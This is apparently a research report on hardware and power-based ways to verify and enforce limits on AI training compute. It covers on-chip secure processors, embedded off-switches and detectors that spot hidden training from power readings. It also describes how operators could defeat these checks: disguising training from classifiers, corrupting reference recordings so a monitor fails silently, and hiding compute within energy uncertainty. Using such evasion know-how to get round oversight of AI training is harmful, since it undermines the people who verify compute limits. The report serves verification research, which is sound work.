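A secure processor on the main die has the best access to the chip's activity, but it could not process all the data it can reach. Petrie and Aarne would like a secure processor to be able to double-check the work of one of the 192 main computing units they count on a Blackwell chip. That would take about half a percent of the chip's computing power, or more than ten trillion operations a second. A small control processor running at 1 GHz performs roughly one billion. It could easily check signatures and read counters,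 but to recheck the chip's calculations it would need much more arithmetic hardware, or it would have to test tiny samples.

The designer could also scatter the secure processor's circuits among the accelerator's own, an option the 2024 interim report mentions. Both attackers and auditors would then struggle to find them.

A chiplet is a small die that shares a package with others. Accelerators already combine dies this way. A Blackwell GPU, for example, has two large processor dies with stacks of memory beside them. If the secure processor had its own chiplet, one company could design it for several makers' accelerators, and inspectors could examine it without seeing the accelerator's design. If the chiplet sat between the accelerator and the outside world, it would be an interlock and would have to keep up with all the chip's NVLink traffic.

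When the checker is a chiplet, the masks no longer guarantee that it is present, because the factory adds it during packaging. Someone who diverted bare accelerator dies could package them without the checker, but this would take one of the few advanced packaging plants. Cryptographically pairing the accelerator die with the chiplet would prevent this, as it would for a separate chip.

A secure processor could also be built into the high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Every leading accelerator needs HBM, and it is difficult to manufacture, so an attacker could not easily replace the stacks with ones that lack the secure processor. Logic inside the memory could take snapshots of a model during training, or recompute a few results to check that the accelerator had reported them correctly. Petrie and Aarne also expect this logic to be simpler than most other parts of an accelerator and easier to transfer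 between makes.

Today's HBM has little or no programmable computing ability. Samsung and SK Hynix are trying to add some, to save energy by doing certain calculations without moving the data. Even then, a checker built into one stack could monitor only part of the GPU's work. Results that the GPU keeps in its own caches never reach the memory, and the GPU spreads its data over several stacks, so the checkers would have to combine their records.

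### OpenTitan and Caliptra

A company building one of these blocks could start from an open-source design. Petrie and colleagues suggest extending OpenTitan or Caliptra. Both are roots of trust, which run first, hold a device's keys and check everything that starts after them.

Google began OpenTitan in 2018 with lowRISC, a British non-profit, and other partners. The first version, Earl Grey, is a separate chip made by the Taiwanese company Nuvoton. Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) announced in March that Chromebooks containing the chip were on sale, and that Google expected to put it in its data centres later that year. The developers run more than 40,000 tests on the design every night.

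A second version, Darjeeling, is more relevant here because it is made to go inside a larger chip. lowRISC (2023) published an early release of it in November 2023. Darjeeling has its own small processor, memory and cryptographic circuits, and is always on. It exchanges messages with the host chip through shared areas of memory, and a separate controller moves larger amounts of data between the two. It can serve a whole chip or a single chiplet. OpenTitan's datasheet lists unfinished parts, including the logic that filters Darjeeling's requests to the rest of the chip.

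Rivos, which designs AI chips, has come closest to putting an open secure processor inside one. It told The Stack (*Commercial production of OpenTitan is a RISC-V landmark*) that it had adapted OpenTitan to sit on its own chip's die, with a copy in each chiplet so that the chiplets can establish trust in one another. According to OpenTitan's timeline, Rivos announced in October 2025 that it had securely provisioned a Darjeeling-based root of trust. Provisioning means loading each chip with its own keys and settings during production. Rivos built the processor for ordinary security, and it does not enforce any rule on training.

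Caliptra exists only as a block that other companies build into their chips. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia founded the project and still decide its technical direction. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025), a set of slides from the group that hosts the project, lists data-centre CPUs, GPUs and storage drives as the devices it is meant for. Caliptra gives a chip a cryptographic identity, records which firmware the chip has loaded and signs statements about both. Version 2.0 added a second small processor on which the chip's maker can run its own firmware. CHIPS Alliance (2025) released the design of version 2.1 that October.

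The number of accelerators that contain Caliptra is harder to establish. In April 2024, Dark Reading's *Chip Giants Finalize Spec to Bake Security Into Silicon* reported that the first chips with Caliptra would reach the market in 2026. Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* lists Caliptra among the open-source projects in Google's security hardware. Nvidia's role is encouraging because the largest maker of accelerators has already helped develop a block whose design outsiders can read.

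Both projects help prove which code a chip has loaded, but neither measures what the chip computes. They could hold the keys and check the signatures for a rule about training, but someone else would have to supply the rule. Adding an operating licence would take a modest amount of work, and Caliptra's second processor looks like a natural place to run it. Counting the operations in a training run would also require the accelerator's designer to connect the security block to reliable counters.

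### Embedded off-switches

A single secure processor, however well made, gives attackers a single target. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading thousands of tiny ones across the die. Each is a complete licence checker that controls one small piece of the accelerator.

1. When the chip powers on, every block has a usage allowance of zero, and the circuits it controls do not work.
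2. The block generates a random 128-bit number from electrical noise.
3. A controller on the chip collects the numbers from all the blocks, and the owner sends them to the regulator.
4. If the regulator approves, it uses its private key to sign a licence for each number, and the owner loads the licences into the chip.
5. Each block checks that its licence matches the number it generated and that the signature is valid. If so, it adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
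6. The allowance falls by one with every operation. When it reaches zero, the block stops its piece of the chip until a new licence arrives.

The random number prevents an owner from using a licence twice, as it does in the version of Petrie's firmware licensing that needed no secure memory. If a million chips each had 10,000 blocks, and every block received two licences a day for five years, regulators would issue about 3.65 × 10¹³ licences. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible 128-bit numbers, so the chance that a new number matches one from any earlier licence is around 1 in 10²⁵.

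The circuits under each block's control can be very simple. Petrie's example is a switch that sends data left if the first bit of the address is 0 and right if it is 1. The chip can't do useful work if thousands of these switches stop passing data. The designer can put each switch's transistors beside those that check the licence, so anyone who tries to cut out the check risks destroying the switch.

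An attacker here has to succeed thousands of times on every chip, whereas in computer security one success is usually enough. One known method is to edit the circuits with a focused ion beam, a tool that can cut and rejoin wires on a die. Petrie notes that the most common of these tools are too coarse for the features on current AI chips. Even with a better tool that needed only a minute per block, an attacker would need a week of continuous work to unlock a chip with 10,000 blocks, and one machine would need about 190 years to unlock 10,000 chips. Judged by how hard it is to unlock the thousandth chip, this design resists physical attack better than any other covered so far.

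Copying a block 10,000 times does not protect it against a mistake in its design, because every copy has the same mistake. Nor does it help if someone steals the regulator's private key. The blocks also share a power supply, so an attacker might try to disturb all of them with a single jolt. Petrie suggests making the blocks run their checks at random times, so that one jolt can't disrupt every check.

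Petrie would mix several kinds of block on each chip so that a single flaw is less likely to affect them all. One kind replaces the random number with a counter, which needs about 2,000 one-time memory bits for daily licences over five years. Another uses a secret key that the block shares with the regulator. A third uses no cryptography, in case someone eventually finds a way to break the signatures. It stores 10,000 secret bits, and each month the regulator must state the values of 50 that the block picks at random.

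The last of these is weaker than Petrie estimates. After 100 licences, an attacker who kept a record would know at most half of the secret bits. About 25 of the next 50 would be unknown, and guessing them at one attempt a second would take about a year if the 50 stayed the same. But the attacker could restart the block after each wrong guess and get a new set of 50. Each bit would then have a 0.75 chance of being either known or guessed correctly, so an attempt would succeed with probability 0.75⁵⁰, or about 1 in 1.8 million. At two seconds per attempt, one for the new request and one for the check, success would take about six weeks on average. A designer could fix this with longer delays or more bits per licence.

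### The cost of 10,000 blocks

Petrie claims that 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100. The largest part of each block is the circuit that checks signatures, and a published compact design needs just under 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate, that is 36,000 transistors, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000 for the whole block:

10,000 blocks × 40,000 transistors = 400 million transistors

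400 million ÷ 80 billion = 0.5%

The arithmetic is right, but it gives the blocks' share of the chip's transistors rather than its area, and some circuits pack transistors more tightly than others. An H100 die measures 814 square millimetres, so blocks of average density would cover about 4 square millimetres. The figure leaves out the wiring that carries licences to 10,000 places, and the duplicate counters and glitch detectors that Petrie recommends as extra protection. Even if these additions quadrupled the area, the blocks would take up only 2% of the die, so lack of space is unlikely to stop a manufacturer from adding them.

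Other drawbacks look more serious. Signals in a fast chip have to arrive within a fraction of a nanosecond, and a block in the wrong place could slow every signal that passes through it. Petrie would therefore place the blocks where signals have time to spare. Blocks can also fail. If one block in a million broke during its service life, about 1% of chips with 10,000 blocks would contain a broken one, and the manufacturer would need to keep those chips working without creating a weakness that an attacker could exploit.

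Petrie says that each request to the regulator involves about 10 kilobytes of data, which is roughly right for a chip with 1,000 blocks. With 10,000 blocks, the random numbers alone take up 160 kilobytes per chip. A network can easily carry that much, but the owner of a data centre cut off from the internet for security might object. Random numbers look the same as encrypted data, so the owner could not easily tell whether they contained secrets.

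Restarts are also a problem, as they were for offline licensing in firmware. Petrie suggests licences lasting several days so that a data centre can keep running if its network connection breaks, but these would not help after a power cut, which resets every allowance to zero.

Nobody has reported building an embedded off-switch, even as a prototype. Ansari lists on-chip metering, which includes Petrie's blocks, as still needing research and development. Ansari also points out that no single tamper-proof barrier protects blocks scattered over a die. Petrie allows for a secure enclosure as an additional layer, and the manufacturer could in principle make one the size of the chip.

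The off-switch also works the same way whatever the chip is running. Petrie suggests that later versions could issue licences for particular models, but has not designed those versions. There is some evidence that built-in controls could at least slow a chip by degrees instead of stopping it. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) simulated an Nvidia A100 with adjustable limits on its caches. In the simulation, the limits cut performance by up to 80% and required fewer than about 10,000 added flip-flops (circuits that each store one bit).

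### How long it would take

Petrie and Aarne estimate that accelerators with built-in hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace those without it in frontier AI development, counting from the day a manufacturer starts serious work. They roughly estimate that adding the hardware to all the leading designs would take 1 to 4 years. Older chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to become obsolete, based on data on Nvidia's chips from the research institute Epoch AI.

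| | Fastest | Slowest |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the hardware to leading designs | 1 year | 4 years |
| Displacing older chips | 2.7 years | 3.9 years |
| Total | 3.7 years | 7.9 years |

The second period depends on how fast the world's stock of computing power grows. The estimate used Epoch's figure of 2.3 times a year. If every chip sold after a certain date had the new hardware, and nobody retired any old ones, the old chips' share of total computing power would be 1 ÷ 2.3ᵗ after *t* years. "Displaced" here means that this share has fallen to between 11% (after 2.7 years) and 4% (after 3.9 years).

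Faster growth would shorten the wait. If the stock tripled every year, old chips would fall to the same shares in about 2 and 3 years, and the total estimate would be 3 to 7 years. If the stock grew by only 50% a year, for example because of electricity shortages, old chips would take 5.5 to 8 years to reach those shares, and the total would be 6.5 to 12 years. Petrie and Aarne doubted that the growth could continue past 2030.

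Nvidia's release dates suggest that the first period will be longer than a year. Its recent data-centre architectures have arrived about two years apart, with Hopper in 2022, Blackwell in 2024 and Vera Rubin in 2026, and its 2025 roadmap put the next one, Feynman, in 2028. Petrie and Aarne cite reports that a major change takes Nvidia three years from design to release. If work on a secure processor started now, the processor would be too late for Feynman and would probably go into the following architecture, around 2030. Older chips would then lose their importance in about 2033 or 2034, which is within the original range but towards its slow end.

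The fast end of the range is plausible only if the chip already has most of the hardware. An accelerator that shipped with Caliptra, for example, might need only new firmware and a few connections to enforce an operating licence.

Ansari gives a slower estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development and another 4 years for wide deployment, or 5.5 to 8 years in all. The two ranges overlap a good deal, but they are not fully independent evidence, because Ansari took the figures from the full CNAS report, and Onni Aarne co-wrote both that report and the later estimate.

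Either way, built-in hardware would miss Petrie and Aarne's 2027 target for large-scale deployment. Old chips would also still exist after they stopped mattering to leading companies. If the world's stock were equivalent to 10 million H100s, 4% of it would be equivalent to 400,000, or 25 times as many as Meta used to train its largest Llama 3 model. A rule that has to cover every large training run would still need another way to deal with the old chips.

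### Can outsiders trust a block inside a closed chip?

The strongest argument for a separate chip was that outsiders could audit it. They cannot easily audit a secure processor inside an accelerator whose design is secret.

Petrie and Aarne reply that the secure processor can be a separate block with a published design, even if everything around it remains secret. Outsiders could read the design and compare it with physical scans of randomly chosen chips. OpenTitan shows that openness is useful in practice. Fraunhofer AISEC's *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)* describes how the German research institute tested the finished chips against strong attacks before they were used in servers and Chromebooks. The designers strengthened the chip in several ways in response.

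This reply addresses whether the block itself can be trusted, but not whether the rest of the chip gives it accurate and complete information. A secure processor that counts operations depends on wires from the accelerator's counters, and the accelerator's designer could make those counters leave some operations out. A published block would then work as designed but sign a false total. The designer could also add a second route for data that bypasses the block. Inspectors could find neither problem by studying the block, and would have to examine the secret circuits around it.

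Even the block is not completely open. CHIPS Alliance's slides show that a company that builds Caliptra into its chip supplies its own memories, fuses and source of random noise. If the noise were secretly predictable, anyone who knew the pattern might work out the keys the block generates from it.

Embedded off-switches are even harder to audit. Petrie says auditors should examine the chip's physical layout to make sure that every path for computation and data goes through several off-switch blocks. They would need to see nearly the whole accelerator, which publishing the block's design was supposed to make unnecessary.

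A chiplet on the path in and out of the accelerator comes closest to meeting the objection. The 2024 interim report recognised that nobody could fully trust what a secret GPU reports about itself. It proposed, as a minimum, that all data pass through the secure processor and that the processor use its own clock. A chiplet could do both without relying on the accelerator's counters, though inspectors would still have to make sure data had no other way in or out. It would have less information about the computation than a block on the main die.

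The US government can demand documents from Nvidia and send inspectors to its offices, so a secure processor on the main die may be trustworthy enough for export controls. China could do neither, so it would have to trust an American company's claims about a component that can switch off Chinese data centres, even if the company published the design of that one block.

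## Bolt-on devices that measure power

A verifier can add a meter to the power supply of a finished machine, so this method works on accelerators already in use, while a secure processor has to be built into the chip. The meter also does not rely on circuits inside the chip, which outsiders cannot easily inspect, and its readings pass through no hardware or software that the operator controls. However, it records only a single quantity, such as current, many times a second, and the verifier has to deduce everything else from how that quantity rises and falls.

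In 2026, four studies measured or simulated how well a verifier could use power readings and related signals to spot hidden training.

### What a probe on the supply cable records

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) used an H200 NVL, a GPU on a plug-in card that gets most of its power through a cable. They clamped a Rogowski coil around the cable's supply wires. The coil is a loop that picks up the current's magnetic field, so it can be fitted without cutting into the circuit. It responds only to changes in the current, so it shows how the GPU's demand fluctuates but not its steady draw.

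They took about 10 million readings a second for five seconds at a time, a much higher rate than they needed. Nearly all the useful signal lay below 20,000 cycles a second, and accuracy fell by only about two percentage points when they cut the sampling rate to 1/256 of the original.

Training makes the current fluctuate differently from inference because it involves more kinds of work. In inference, the model only runs forwards, from input to prediction. A training step has three phases:

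1. In the forward pass, the model makes predictions for a batch of data.
2. In the backward pass, the GPU works out how each weight should change to reduce the errors. This takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass.
3. In the optimizer update, the GPU changes the weights.

The forward and backward passes keep the GPU's arithmetic units busy. The weight update needs little arithmetic, but the GPU has to read and rewrite all the weights, so it spends most of that time waiting for memory and draws less current. Each training step therefore produces a brief dip in current. Gargiulo and Kulp found that this dip did the most to distinguish training from inference.

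Average activity is a much worse guide. Inference also has busy and quiet phases. A chatbot's GPU computes heavily while it processes the user's prompt (prefill), then mostly waits for memory while it generates the reply (decode). *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tested 286 kinds of non-training work on an H100. In 35% of them, the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic fell within the range typical of training, so a verifier needs to follow the pattern over time.

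### Readings from the chip itself

Nvidia's GPUs already report their power draw, temperature, clock speeds, memory use and how busy they are. Rahman and Tajdari collected nine of these readings once a second without measurably slowing the GPU. The readings contain nothing about a model's weights or training data, and they give a verifier more kinds of information than a probe that measures electrical current.

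A GPU's own power readings appear to be accurate when nobody has tampered with them. Rahman and Tajdari plugged a desktop computer into a household smart plug and compared the power drawn at the wall with the power the GPU reported. For ordinary work, each extra watt the GPU reported came with about 0.97 extra watts at the wall.

Software under the operator's control delivers the readings, and it could invent them or replay a recording of permitted work while a forbidden job runs. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that a better classifier cannot fix this. Rahman and Tajdari assume that the operator cannot alter the counters, that the hardware signs each reading so nobody can swap or replay it, and that secure boot protects the monitoring program. Protections like these would require changing the firmware or the chip, so chip telemetry has the same problems as those approaches.

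Measuring power is more useful when the suspect rents GPU time from a cloud company. The customer does not control the host computer, so the company can collect the readings without the customer's help.

An outside meter can also add to the GPU's own telemetry, even when that telemetry is trustworthy. Some methods of hiding training made the computer's main processor work much harder, which the smart plug detected but the GPU's readings missed. With those methods, the parts of the computer other than the GPU used 180–230 watts, compared with 68–80 watts during ordinary AI and scientific work.

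### Recognising training

Rahman and Tajdari ran 162 different workloads on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, for a total of 1,404 runs. They trained a random forest, a program that combines the votes of hundreds of decision trees, to classify 30-second stretches of telemetry. It distinguished training from other workloads with 98.2% accuracy and misclassified 3.06% of the non-training samples as training. Each time they left one GPU model out of the classifier's training data and tested it on that model, accuracy was above 99%.

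Gargiulo and Kulp recorded 930 traces on a single H200 with their current probe. The traces covered inference and three kinds of training on 17 openly available language models with 4 billion to 21 billion parameters, plus 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier first detected whether the GPU was doing AI work, then whether that work was training. It was right 97% of the time on models left out of its training data. Always answering "training" would have been right 55% of the time.

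The two results suggest that recognising undisguised training is nearly solved, at least on a few GPUs. Recognising training that the operator tries to hide is a harder problem.

In each of five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari invented new ways to disguise training, then added the disguises to the classifier's training data. The improved classifier caught every disguise it had been trained on. To estimate how it would do against a new one, they left out one family of disguises at a time and tested the classifier on that family. Accuracy averaged 95.2% against disguises designed without access to the classifier, but fell to 43–87% when the evader could inspect an earlier version of it. The classifier detected at least 99.6% of samples from attempts to hide training across several GPUs, though the largest servers in the study had only eight GPUs.

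Gargiulo and Kulp tested four disguises, which gave them another 680 traces. They trained their classifier on three disguises at a time and tested it on the fourth. It caught at least 99% of the disguised training for three of the four, but only 48–88% for the hardest. They then added a rule that detects the optimizer's dip, which raised that figure to at least 98%. They tuned the rule to add no false alarms on their own recordings of ordinary work, but it added some on recordings left out of the tuning.

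On the four models for which Gargiulo and Kulp measured the slowdown, these disguises reduced training throughput by 28% to 69%, so training on the same amount of data would take 1.4 to 3.3 times as long. The hardest disguise to detect also limited how much of the model the operator could change, so it is probably a poor way to train a frontier model from scratch.

### One meter for a whole data centre

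An H200 NVL has its own supply cable, so it is easy to attach a clamp-on sensor. A machine like the NVL72 delivers power through regulators on shared boards. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says that measuring each chip precisely could require redesigning the server to fit a device between every chip and its power supply. A few standard meters could measure the whole building instead, but their readings would include cooling, network switches and general-purpose processors.

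A large training run should still be detectable from outside the building. Its GPUs compute together, then pause together about once a second to exchange results. According to published measurements, their power draw falls by around 30% during each pause.

In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested whether a meter could pick out this rhythm. They had no measurements from a real facility, so they simulated one. In their simulation, a single large job accounted for 90% of the AI load's peak power, with small training jobs in the background. The detector had to tell whether the large job was training or inference.

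The difficulty is that the rhythm drifts as hardware warms up or a slow GPU holds back the rest. They borrowed a method, called Viterbi tracking, that researchers had used to follow drifting tones in sonar and gravitational-wave data:

1. The detector cuts five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second pieces.
2. For each piece, it measures how strongly the power fluctuates at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second.
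3. It looks for a path through the pieces that stays on strong frequencies, with a penalty for every jump from one frequency to another.
4. If the best path scores high enough, the detector reports training. Kimpson and colleagues set the threshold so that permitted work would exceed it 1% of the time.

The tracker detected at least 96% of undisguised training, however much the rhythm drifted. A simpler test that looked for one fixed frequency detected 98% when the rhythm was steady but only 23% when it drifted moderately.

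The meter can be simple, but it has to take at least two readings a second and average over no more than half a second. When the simulated meter averaged over a full second, the ups and downs largely cancelled out and detection fell to 32%.

Kimpson and colleagues tried eight kinds of disguise at 46 settings, and the tracker caught at least 95% of the training in 43 of them. One disguise, in its strongest form, hid training in 73% of five-minute samples and should not have slowed the GPUs down. But it made the model learn less from the same work. In an experiment with a very small language model, the operator needed 93% more computation to reach the same quality, and 267% more with a less effective version of the disguise. Nobody knows whether the increase would be similar for a frontier model.

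The tracker detects a rhythm in power use, but large batches of inference can produce a rhythm similar to training's, and a GPU's own power management can produce slow oscillations. Some data centres may also install equipment to smooth their demand, because large swings cause problems for the grid. That would weaken or erase the signal at the building's meter, so the verifier would need another meter between the smoothing equipment and the GPUs.

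### Checking against declared work

The classifiers from Rahman and Tajdari and from Gargiulo and Kulp learn what training looks like, so training disguised in a sufficiently new way might get past them. A verifier could instead learn what the permitted work looks like and investigate anything else. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* outlined this approach, and Kimpson (2026) tested it in November in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*.

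The operator first declares what a GPU will run. The verifier then records the current the GPU draws during that work, as a reference. In Kimpson's experiment, the declared work was prefill, decode and idling, all on one H200 NVL running a small language model. The probe was again a coil around the supply cable, so it missed any current the card drew through its slot on the circuit board. Kimpson recorded a total of 23.4 hours, including training and attempts to hide it.

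The detector is an isolation forest. It repeatedly divides the reference recordings at random and counts the divisions needed to separate a given five-second sample from the rest. Unusual samples need fewer divisions and get higher scores. Kimpson used other recordings of declared work to choose the score that counts as suspicious. The monitor scores a new sample every second and raises an alarm when three out of five in a row are suspicious.

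On the test day, Kimpson hid bursts of training lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes inside declared inference. The monitor detected all 188 complete episodes, although it had no examples of training to learn from. In 47 of them, an alarm was already on when the episode began. The median delay before a new alarm was 3.0 seconds. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. In separate tests of five kinds of disguise, it flagged at least 99.9% of the samples that contained training.

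A conventional classifier that Kimpson trained on the same GPU also caught all 188 episodes. Two classifiers that Kimpson rebuilt from Gargiulo and Kulp's published data did worse. The one trained on disguised workloads caught the hidden training in Kimpson's recordings, but it also labelled all of the declared prefill as training. The one trained only on ordinary workloads rarely made that mistake, but it completely missed one of three hidden runs. Differences in the measuring equipment may explain part of this, but the results are still a reason not to send one ready-made classifier to every data centre.

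Kimpson's results are promising but come from an easy case. The model had only 168 million parameters, and the operator declared only three kinds of work. A cloud company might run thousands of kinds, and the verifier would need recordings of every one. The tests also left out the disguise that had worked best against the earlier classifiers, and none of the disguises tested adapted to the detector.

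### Loud and silent failures

The check can also fail because of a bad reference. Kimpson distinguishes loud failures, which the verifier would notice, from silent ones, which it would not.

A loud failure happens when the reference leaves out some declared work, so the monitor flags that work as suspicious whenever it runs. When Kimpson used a reference containing only decode, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time that the GPU sat idle. Such a monitor is useless, but the fault is obvious.

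The detector can fail silently if it is set up with the wrong recordings. The verifier uses some recordings to train the detector on what is normal and others to set the alarm threshold. If the second group contains work that was missing from the first, that work gets high scores and raises the threshold, and hidden training can then score below it. In one such test, the monitor missed all 188 episodes of hidden training and raised no alarms on declared decode or idling, so the operator appeared to be following the rules.

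An inspector could cause this by mistake, or an operator could cause it deliberately by including training in the reference recordings. Kimpson recommends making the recordings over several days with the verifier present. A reference from a single session wrongly flagged 29% of the same workload on other days.

The verifier should also occasionally run known training to check that the monitor still detects it. This would have exposed the monitor that missed all 188 episodes, because that monitor flagged only 0.17% of openly run training. But the check would not expose every silent failure. When the reference was corrupted more subtly, the monitor still detected open training but missed training that ran alongside declared work. The verifier therefore needs test cases that resemble the hidden work it is worried about.

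### How much work can the energy hide?

Patterns in a GPU's power readings can show what kind of work it is doing. Total energy might show how much work it has done, because every operation uses energy. Baker and colleagues suggest using this for compute accounting, by checking whether the declared jobs add up to the total work estimated from the meters.

Rahman and Tajdari call energy a fundamental constraint, because training on a given amount of text takes about three times as much computation as running inference on it. But the verifier can only use this if it knows how much energy the declared work should have taken. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that this is very uncertain. The total energy is:

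energy = declared operations × energy per declared operation + hidden operations × energy per hidden operation + overhead

The meter measures only total power. The energy per operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls.

They measured the uncertainty on Nvidia A100s, which can perform up to 312 trillion operations a second in a common 16-bit format. Suppose the declared work uses 42% of that, or 131 trillion operations a second. Each operation took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), so the declared work could use anywhere from 144 to 287 watts. Overhead adds another 41 watts of uncertainty. An operator whose declared work is as cheap as possible could therefore use about 184 watts for something else without exceeding what an honest operator might draw. The cheapest hidden operations cost about 0.51 picojoules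 each:

184 watts ÷ 0.51 picojoules ≈ 361 trillion hidden operations a second

That is 1.16 times the GPU's full 16-bit capacity. It can exceed 1 because the hidden work could use a faster format.

This is a worst case that perhaps no single real schedule can reach. But Kimpson and colleagues built a schedule that ran on a real A100 and hid work equal to 41% of the chip's capacity. If the same share were possible in a data centre with 100,000 GPUs, the operator could hide the work of 41,000, more than twice as many as Meta used for its largest Llama 3 model. Kimpson and colleagues don't extend their estimate to whole facilities, so this figure only indicates the scale.

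If the verifier could rerun the declared work on its own hardware and knew how fast the operator's chip was running, the worst case would fall from 1.16 to about 0.34. Nobody yet has a deployable way to observe the chip's speed. The worst case would fall further, to 0.059, if the verifier could also assume that the GPU is never cold and that hidden work uses at least as much energy per operation as the two measured samples of real AI work. Even then, 5.9% of 100,000 GPUs is 5,900 GPUs. Energy totals may be useful for confirming other evidence, but they are too imprecise to enforce a cap on training alone.

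### False alarms across 100,000 GPUs

Very few operators will be cheating at any given time, so most alarms in a large monitoring system could be false. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flagged about 3% of 30-second samples. If 100,000 GPUs were all doing permitted work, that rate would produce about 3,000 false flags every 30 seconds.

Kimpson's monitor waits for repeated warnings, so it does much better. But one false alarm every 8.8 hours on each GPU still adds up:

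100,000 GPUs ÷ 8.8 hours ≈ 11,000 false alarms an hour

That is about three alarms a second. No inspectorate could follow them all up, especially since an alarm means only that the GPU did something different from what the operator declared.

A rate based on one alarm is extremely uncertain. If false alarms occur independently and at a constant rate, the 95% range is one every 350 hours to one every 1.6 hours. For 100,000 GPUs, that means about 290 to 63,000 false alarms an hour.

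There is even less data for busy GPUs. Of the 8.8 hours, 8.35 were idle time, and the one false alarm came then. The other 28 minutes were decode, with no prefill. The monitor raised no alarms during decode, but Kimpson calculates that with so little data, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as 6.3 an hour, which would mean 630,000 an hour across 100,000 GPUs.

It would take far more testing to show that the system would produce less than one false alarm an hour across 100,000 GPUs. The rate on each GPU would have to be below one per 100,000 hours. To establish this with 95% confidence, researchers would need about 300,000 GPU-hours of declared work without a false alarm, which would take 1,000 GPUs about two weeks.

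The verifier doesn't have to treat every GPU separately, however. A frontier training run uses thousands of GPUs at once, whereas independent false alarms would be scattered. Suppose each false alarm lasts ten seconds. The number of GPUs falsely in alarm at any moment would then be:

| Source of the rate | False alarms per GPU-hour | Per hour across 100,000 GPUs | GPUs in alarm at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|
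| Low end of the 95% range | 0.0029 | 290 | 1 |
| One alarm in 8.8 hours | 0.11 | 11,000 | 31 |
| High end of the 95% range | 0.63 | 63,000 | 175 |
| Upper limit for decode | 6.3 | 630,000 | 1,750 |

If an average of 31 alarms went off at once by chance, the number would almost never exceed 60. Even with an average of 1,750, it would almost never exceed 2,000. The verifier could ignore fewer than 2,000 simultaneous alarms and still notice a run the size of Llama 3's, which used 16,000 GPUs. It would miss runs too small to set off 2,000 alarms, but a rule about frontier training might not cover them.

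This calculation depends heavily on false alarms being independent, and in a real data centre they often would not be. A company might launch a new model on 20,000 GPUs in one afternoon, or update the software on all of them overnight. If the reference did not include the new work, all of those GPUs could trigger alarms together, just as they would in a hidden training run. There is some sign of this in Kimpson's results, where the few decode samples that the detector wrongly flagged all came at the very start of a run, and large jobs start on many GPUs at once.

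The verifier can also combine evidence over time. In the facility study, Kimpson and colleagues set the detector so that permitted work would trigger it in 1% of five-minute samples, or about three times a day. To judge a whole day, they gave each sample a number, which is large if the sample looks unusual and between 0.5 and 1 if it looks ordinary. They multiplied these numbers and raised an alarm when the product passed 1,000. The highest possible number is about 35, so two such samples in a row would be enough. A facility doing only permitted work should have at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of setting off the alarm, however long the verifier watches, provided its samples are independent.

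In the simulation, this rule raised three false alarms in 2,000 days of permitted work. Within a day, it caught 87% of the runs that used the most effective disguise. The rest could have gone on much longer, because many looked almost exactly like permitted work.

A meter on the whole building automatically combines the power signals from all its chips. When GPUs train in step, their power swings add up, so 100 times as many GPUs produce a swing 100 times as large, while unrelated fluctuations partly cancel out and grow only about tenfold. The building's supply is therefore a more promising place to look for a frontier run than 100,000 separate cables. The most useful next experiment is a test at a real facility, since the only evidence at that scale so far is synthetic.

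### What a meter cannot show or stop

None of the detectors in the four studies estimates a model's size or identifies its training data or purpose. A hospital fine-tuning a model to read X-rays and a company training one for cyberattacks could produce the same power pattern. The signal also does not show whether a model has changed. When Kimpson ran training that discarded every update, the monitor flagged it just as it flagged real training. A verifier would need taps on the network cables to find out what data the chips were exchanging.

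Very detailed readings may reveal more than this. Gargiulo and Kulp note that researchers have worked out the structure of neural networks from the magnetic fields around GPUs. That would worry an operator with trade secrets more than it would help a verifier, since no one has shown that it works against someone trying to prevent it. A slower meter that covers the whole building would probably be easier for the operator to accept. Baker and colleagues also suggest having inspectors read the devices on site, under the owner's supervision, and letting the owner take apart a random sample.

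The meter must also measure all the power used. Baker and colleagues recommend inspections for hidden cables and unmetered backup generators, and suggest comparing the readings with the heat the building gives off. The probes themselves would need seals or other protection against tampering.

A meter can't stop a computation. The verifier could pair it with a switch in the power supply, but cutting the power would stop every job on that circuit, including permitted ones, and the operator could restart the forbidden run elsewhere from its last saved copy. Without such a switch, power measurement only works against violators who want to stay hidden, since one acting openly can unclip the probe.

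## Controls in network cards and switches

GPUs send one another data through network interface cards (NICs) and switches, which an operator can replace without changing the GPUs. A NIC that the verifier trusts could record this data, read it or block it. A power meter can detect that thousands of GPUs are working in step, but not what they are sending one another.

### Why large jobs have to communicate

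Meta's largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. At two bytes each, they fill 810 gigabytes. An H100 GPU has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it takes 11 of them just to hold the model, and training needs several times more memory for intermediate results. A single GPU would also have needed about 2,400 years to do the training that Meta described, which took 54 days on 16,000 GPUs.

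Developers therefore spread a large job over many GPUs. Some GPUs hold different parts of the model and pass intermediate results from one part to the next. Others hold copies of the same part, work on different text and then average the changes they calculate. In ordinary training, they do this averaging at every step, which can mean once a second.

A device on the network can observe which machines are working together, how much data they exchange and how often. It can also read the data if the data is unencrypted or the device has the keys. Petrie and Aarne point out that a network card can also copy the contents of GPU memory, using direct memory access. To enforce a rule, the device could refuse a connection, slow it down, or encrypt the data so that only approved machines can use it.

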